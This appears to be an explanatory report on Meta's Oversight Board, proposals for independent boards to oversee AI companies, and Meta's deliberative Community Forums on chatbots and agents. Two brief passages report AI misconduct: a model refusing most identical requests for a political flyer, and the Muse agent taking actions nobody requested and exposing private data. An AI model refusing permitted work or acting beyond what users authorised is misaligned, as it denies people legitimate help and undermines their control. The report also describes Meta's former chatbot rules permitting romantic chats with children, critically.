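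This is the closest the Board has come to examining a Meta model from the inside. It follows from the Board's existing job, because if Meta uses a language model to decide which posts stay up, the model's behaviour is part of content moderation. However, Meta decides how much the Board sees. Outsiders can repeat the July tests with the published prompts, but they will not be able to check conclusions that rest on confidential material.

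### Talks with AI companies

The Board has wanted to work beyond Meta for some time. In *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (December 2025), it urged all platforms to accept "some form of independent oversight". Two months later, Carozza's *What We're Working on Next* (2026) promised help for Meta and the wider industry, with a focus on AI and young people.

The Board began private talks with Meta in autumn 2025 about changing its governing documents so that it could work with other firms. An unnamed source in Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* (April 2026) said some AI companies had privately signalled that they were open to the idea. In December, Carozza described the discussions with AI companies as "really preliminary" and declined to name the companies. Meta had not indicated whether it would agree to the changes.

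Meta has readily amended the documents before, for instance when the Board's trust funded a new body to settle moderation disputes in Europe. AI companies are a more awkward case because Meta competes with them. Board members have received years of briefings on the private workings of Meta's moderation systems, and Engadget's source questioned how the Board would protect that information while advising a rival. Meta has since given confidential access for the moderation study, which makes this concern more serious.

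Meta did not explain its position publicly. Its spokesperson pointed Engadget to its existing funding commitment and said that "nothing has changed". Platformer reported that Meta had long encouraged the Board to find other sources of money. AI companies are the most obvious source, but the Board cannot formally work with them without Meta's consent.

In the meantime, the Board has relied on publishing. When it announced Meta's extra funding in May, Carozza said the Board would share its lessons with AI developers. On 1 October, the day it announced the moderation study, the Board addressed them in an open letter, the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). None of this requires a company to take part, and as of July no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

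### Would a similar board work for AI companies?

Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* examined how AI companies could set up ethics boards to reduce the risks from their systems, and used Meta's Oversight Board as an existing example. Members of Meta's Board have since made the argument for such boards more specific, often using Anthropic as their test case.

In early 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board, responded in the Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. She objected that the document gave users no rights and provided no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. Anthropic wrote the rules and would also decide what they meant in a disputed case. That September, she returned to the design of AI oversight in *Tying Tech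 to the Mast* (2026).

Two other members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), make the most detailed proposal in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They argue that legislation is necessary but too slow to keep up with AI by itself, and they want companies to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Such a body would need money that the company cannot take back, and members with fixed terms whom the company could remove only for cause. It would judge the company against standards, such as international human-rights law, that the company could not change whenever they became inconvenient. Some of its decisions would be binding, and the company would have to respond publicly to the rest.

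They credit Anthropic with going further than many of its peers, because a separate trust appoints a majority of its directors. But they complain that the trust's governing agreement was not public, that its trustees served only one year, and that shareholders could override it in ways few people understood. Choosing directors is also a different job from hearing complaints about particular decisions.

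The Oversight Board falls short of these standards. Yoshino and Lemos call for a remit that can adapt to a company's new challenges, but the Board cannot extend its remit to Meta's chatbot without Meta's agreement. They acknowledge that the Board is "far from perfect" and that content moderation differs from AI governance, but maintain that both face the same problem of constraining private power.

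The Board's case-by-case method suits posts better than it suits AI models. In a podcast for Lawfare, Yoshino compared the Board's work to judicial review, with Meta's Community Standards in the role of statutes. A court needs a case to decide, and a post makes a good one because it stays the same while the Board considers it and Meta can restore or remove it afterwards. A model's answers vary, even to the same request. In the July study, Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five identical requests for a flyer criticising Erdoğan and complied with the other. The Board could learn little about the next answer from ruling on any one of these. An overseer of models would probably have to examine patterns across many answers, as the Board did in that study, and then order or recommend changes to training. That is closer to an audit than to a court case, and the Board has much less experience with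 audits.

Human-rights law is also a less settled foundation than the proposal suggests. It comes from agreements between states, and no state has authorised the Board to apply it, as Douek noted in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*. An AI company's board would have the same problem. Its interpretations would carry no legal authority, though it could still use the law as a public standard that the company did not write, which Yoshino and Lemos see as the law's main advantage.

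After Meta changed its policies in January 2025 without consulting the Board, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice called on the members to resign together. The coalition, which includes more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and other groups, argued that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The members stayed and later criticised the changes. An AI company that copied the Board's design could likewise change its most important policies before hearing its overseers' objections, unless the oversight body's charter required the company to consult them first.

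## Meta's Community Forums on generative AI

Unlike the Oversight Board's casework, the Community Forums have dealt directly with chatbots, though they began with other subjects. Meta ran a pilot on climate misinformation in 2022, then a forum in which more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in the metaverse. Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) announced a forum on the principles people wanted new AI tools to follow.

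### How a deliberative poll works

The forums on AI use deliberative polling, a method developed in the late 1980s by James Fishkin, director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It is designed to show what a representative group would think after learning about an issue and discussing it, whereas an ordinary poll records what people think on the spot, often about things they have barely considered.

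A polling firm first surveys a sample of the population, and the organisers invite some of those people to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. Afterwards they answer the survey again. A control group takes both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion.

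Meta's first forum on generative AI took place online on 28 and 29 October 2023. Democracy Technologies, a publication that observed the forum, described two sessions of about three hours each and a 50-page information pack. Participants met by video in groups of around ten with no human moderator. Software managed the speaking queue, limited each turn to 45 seconds and nudged people who had not spoken.

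This did not always work well. Many people didn't realise they could end a turn early, so groups sat in silence until the time ran out, and some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing. But the observer also heard real arguments. In a discussion of romantic relationships with chatbots, one person had no objection as long as users were informed, and cited the film *Her*. Another found the idea creepy but thought it might be less harmful than prostitution.

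### Who ran the 2023 forum

Meta sponsored the forum and chose the four countries (Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States), all of which have many Meta users. Its generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural research to policy, says it created the educational materials. An advisory committee vetted them and provided many of the experts. Stanford directed the polling and published the results in Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

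The polling company YouGov recruited 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108. Because it recruited each country's sample separately, Stanford treats the forum as four independent polls. Participants considered 38 proposals, rating most of them from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

### What participants wanted from chatbots

Participants cared a great deal about whether users knew what a chatbot was doing. The table gives the percentage in favour of some of the main proposals before and after deliberation, from Chang and colleagues:

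| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
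| Make chatbots as human-like as possible even if the user is not informed | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| Make chatbots as human-like as possible if the user is informed | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
| Train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
| Let informed users use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |

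Some of the movement came from people making up their minds. The share of Americans who answered "don't know" on the version with deletion rights fell from 10.6% to 2.5%, while opposition fell by only three points. American opposition to using past conversations without notice rose from 35.7% to 51.8%.

Participants agreed less about how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot. Before deliberation, the most popular option among Americans was a reminder with every response, at 33.6%. Afterwards, support for that option fell to 19%, and more preferred a notice at registration (39%) or periodic reminders (37%). No option won a majority in any country, but at most 5% of participants in each thought disclosure was unnecessary.

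The results on romance depended on the wording. In Brazil, 78.2% wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, yet 63.7% agreed that users should be able to interact with chatbots in any legal way they wanted. Many people must have supported both of these conflicting proposals. Views also differed widely within countries. American men were about 20 points more favourable than American women to letting people use chatbots as they liked, including for romance. Even so, more than 70% in every country supported limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, one of the clearest results of the forum.

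### Separating deliberation from drift

People's answers can change between two surveys even without deliberation. They might see something in the news, or the first survey might get them thinking. The control group provides an estimate of this change.

American participants' average rating of the proposal to use past conversations without telling the user fell from 5.11 to 4.15, a drop of about 0.97. The rating in the control group, which did not deliberate, fell from 5.14 to 4.77, a drop of 0.37, or almost two-fifths as much. The difference between the two drops, about 0.6, is the estimated effect of taking part in the forum.

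The same calculation for the version with notice and deletion rights gives a gain of about 0.5, but American participants started at 6.98, half a point below the control group, and both groups finished at 7.50. Deliberation may have persuaded the participants, or they may have started with unusually low ratings that would have risen anyway.

This kind of problem is more serious in the German data, where participants and the control group differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum began. Chance alone would produce about two. The largest gap, about 1.1 points, was on letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots. German participants started out more opposed than the control group and moved towards it, so the apparent effect of deliberation on that question should be interpreted with caution.

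Across the four countries, taking part had a statistically significant effect in 30 of 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum did change some opinions. In the United States, only four of 36 comparisons showed a significant effect. Chang and colleagues argue that the unchanged opinions matter too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, though for those proposals an ordinary survey of the same people would have given Meta much the same answer.

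### How far the results generalise

The recruitment gives reasons to doubt that the results are "generalizable to the general population" of each country. Chang and colleagues make that claim because they weighted the samples to match the population, but YouGov's panels are opt-in, so everyone in the sample had already volunteered to answer surveys. Of the 16,344 people interviewed, 5,476 expressed interest in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 38.9% of those invited took part, or about 9% of those interviewed.

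A low participation rate does not by itself make a sample biased. Weighting can correct for too few young people or too many graduates, but not for a trait that nobody measured, such as willingness to spend a weekend discussing AI. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, about 60% of participants had already used it or a similar chatbot, so they may have been unusually interested in the technology.

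The control group helps to show how deliberation affected willing people, but not whether participants resembled everyone else, because its members had also said they were interested in the forum. A better test of that would be to compare participants with the nearly 10,900 people who declined at the first stage.

The broad results are probably sound. More than 70% of participants supported limiting chatbots to friendship, and recruitment bias would have to be very large for that to be a minority view in all four countries. Results close to 50%, such as American support for human-like chatbots, are much less secure.

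### Meta's summary of the results

Meta published its own summary in April 2024, when Stanford released its report. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Jennifer Broxmeyer, the company's governance director, correctly reported that majorities accepted human-like chatbots if users were informed, but other parts of her account were less accurate.

Broxmeyer wrote that most people supported the use of past conversations as long as users were informed, and that agreement rose through deliberation. Support for that proposal rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. The version that gained support in all four countries also let users see and delete their history, a condition she left out.

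She also said that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. In Stanford's report, 20.5 percentage points is the increase in the share of Germans who could correctly say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", which is a gain in knowledge rather than a change of opinion about how chatbots should behave.

The largest omission from Broxmeyer's key findings was that large majorities wanted companies to train chatbots to avoid romantic relationships. Meta did not conceal this result, since anyone could find it in Stanford's full report, but someone who read only the summary would not have known that participants had discussed the subject.

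### What Meta did with the findings

Meta did not agree in advance on how it would respond to the forum. Democracy Technologies reported that some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them or what would happen to their answers. Kris Rose, then Meta's head of governance insights, told the publication that "the commitment is very real". When the results came out, Broxmeyer wrote only that they "can help plan for future work".

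Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, gives the fullest account of what followed the forum. Meta says the forum guided transparency and disclosure features, such as user notifications, and informed its approach to chatbot memory. It also says the findings helped designers and product experts choose a more neutral default experience for AI agents.

These effects are plausible, and the neutral default comes close to a decision about model behaviour. But Meta does not name a product, give a date or explain what its teams would otherwise have done, so outsiders cannot check how much the forum mattered. Meta also does not attribute any change in a model's training to the forum. It was more specific about the metaverse forum, which it says played "a direct role" in adding mute assist, a speech-detection tool, to its virtual worlds.

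Meta says it designed the 2023 forum to provide lasting principles that it can apply to many decisions as the technology changes. This is a fair reason not to expect a feature for every proposal. It also makes the forum's influence very hard to disprove, because almost any later decision about privacy or memory could count as following a principle.

### The internal chatbot standards

In August 2025, journalists obtained a document that allowed a more direct comparison. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of internal rules on what Meta's chatbots could produce. Staff and contractors used the rules when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

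The standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They permitted descriptions of a child's attractiveness but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let Meta's assistant write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and produce false claims about a public figure if it added a disclaimer.

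Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised and declined to share the updated rules, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

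The forum had not asked about children, and all its participants were adults. But they had favoured keeping romance out of chatbots even for adults, so they very likely would not have accepted it for minors. The passage on race also fits poorly with their views on offensive material. After deliberation, between 66% and 73% in each country wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default, and no more than 41% thought an assistant should be able to give responses that some people might find offensive.

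This does not prove that Meta read the forum's results and rejected them. The passages may predate the forum, and the published reports do not date them. US senator Josh Hawley tried to find out when Meta wrote them. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired, demanded every version of the standards, and asked who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect. But almost two years after the forum, the consultation had not led Meta to remove rules that clearly conflicted with what participants wanted.

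Meta responded more quickly to outside scrutiny. It deleted the passages within weeks of Reuters' questions and later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, as The Decoder reported in *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In July 2026 it added alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI, according to *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026).

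### The 2024 and 2025 forums on AI agents

Meta's next forum on generative AI, in October 2024, was about agents, which can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. It involved 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) and Meta's figures. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls. They preferred agents tailored to their culture or region, and favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

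Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* also set out several commitments. Meta would publish more about how it acted on the forums and support independent researchers who wanted to study the data. Stanford would hold calls with past participants to share the findings and Meta's response.

Meta has only partly kept the promise to publish more. Its account of the 2023 forum now describes some effects, but *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, names no change to a product or model. Meta calls the forum "an important step toward understanding peoples’ perspectives" and connects the results to its plans for "personal superintelligence", meaning powerful AI tailored to each person.

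In November 2025, Stanford organised a forum with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. It brought together 503 people from India and the United States. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing material, and some of the reviewers also served as expert panellists, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk or repetitive tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those tasks if an agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that asked about their cultural norms over agents that guessed them from location or language.

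Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* repeats these findings but does not commit the company to any specific action. Meta hopes the forum will be a "blueprint" for further collaboration, and Stanford planned another for 2026 with more companies. Meta held a separate forum on wearable devices that month, with 550 people from the same two countries. One of its questions was who should set the rules for the technology, according to Meta's list of forums.

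Soon after forum participants said they wanted control over agents, Meta was promoting Muse, an agent that acts on a user's behalf, in autumn 2026. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported that Muse had taken actions nobody requested, and that employees worried it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. These may have been unintended technical faults, so they are weak evidence that Meta disregarded the forum. But participants' preference for user approval protects people only if Meta builds the product to respect it reliably.

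### Who sets the agenda?

Outside researchers have questioned how much a forum can achieve when a company commissions it. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares the purposes, designs and outcomes of projects by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and sets them against the broader aims of deliberative democracy. Canning Malkin told Democracy Technologies that even governments rarely approach deliberation as neutral parties, and that they limit what it can cover before anyone selects the participants or experts. She sees the choice of agenda as a question of who has power and how they want to use it.

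Participants in Meta's forums could reject individual proposals, but they could not replace the agenda. The 2024 forum asked how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. The 2023 proposals covered many details of how a chatbot might behave, but none addressed whether children should have access to one or whether Meta should have to follow the forum's results.

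A company also faces less pressure than a government to respond to citizens' recommendations. Governments ignore them too, but Democracy Technologies pointed out that voters can hold governments to account for it. Meta's users can complain or leave, but they cannot vote out its management.

The organisers have a reasonable defence. Rose called the question of follow-up "fair" and said it was understandable that people wanted proof of commitment from a company new to such exercises. He argued that a wider range of views could only improve Meta's products. The Behavioural Insights Team maintains that the forums are feasible, support informed discussion and produce recommendations companies can use. Participants in every country rated the 2023 event at least 8 out of 10, although these ratings don't measure how much influence they had.

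Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that people affected by a policy should have a right to discuss it and to understand why it was adopted, and that democratic input is essential to holding AI companies accountable. The forums let a small sample of people discuss policies but do much less to explain why Meta adopts them. Meta must publish a response to each of the Oversight Board's recommendations, but it does not do so for each forum proposal.

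In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) described the forums as "initial steps" in a promising direction, but argued that democratising AI requires democratic governance. As a modest next step, Democracy Technologies suggested that Meta commit to a specific form of response before a forum begins. In its description of the process in June 2026, Meta still promised only that the findings would "inform" its decisions and that it would publish updates on its progress.
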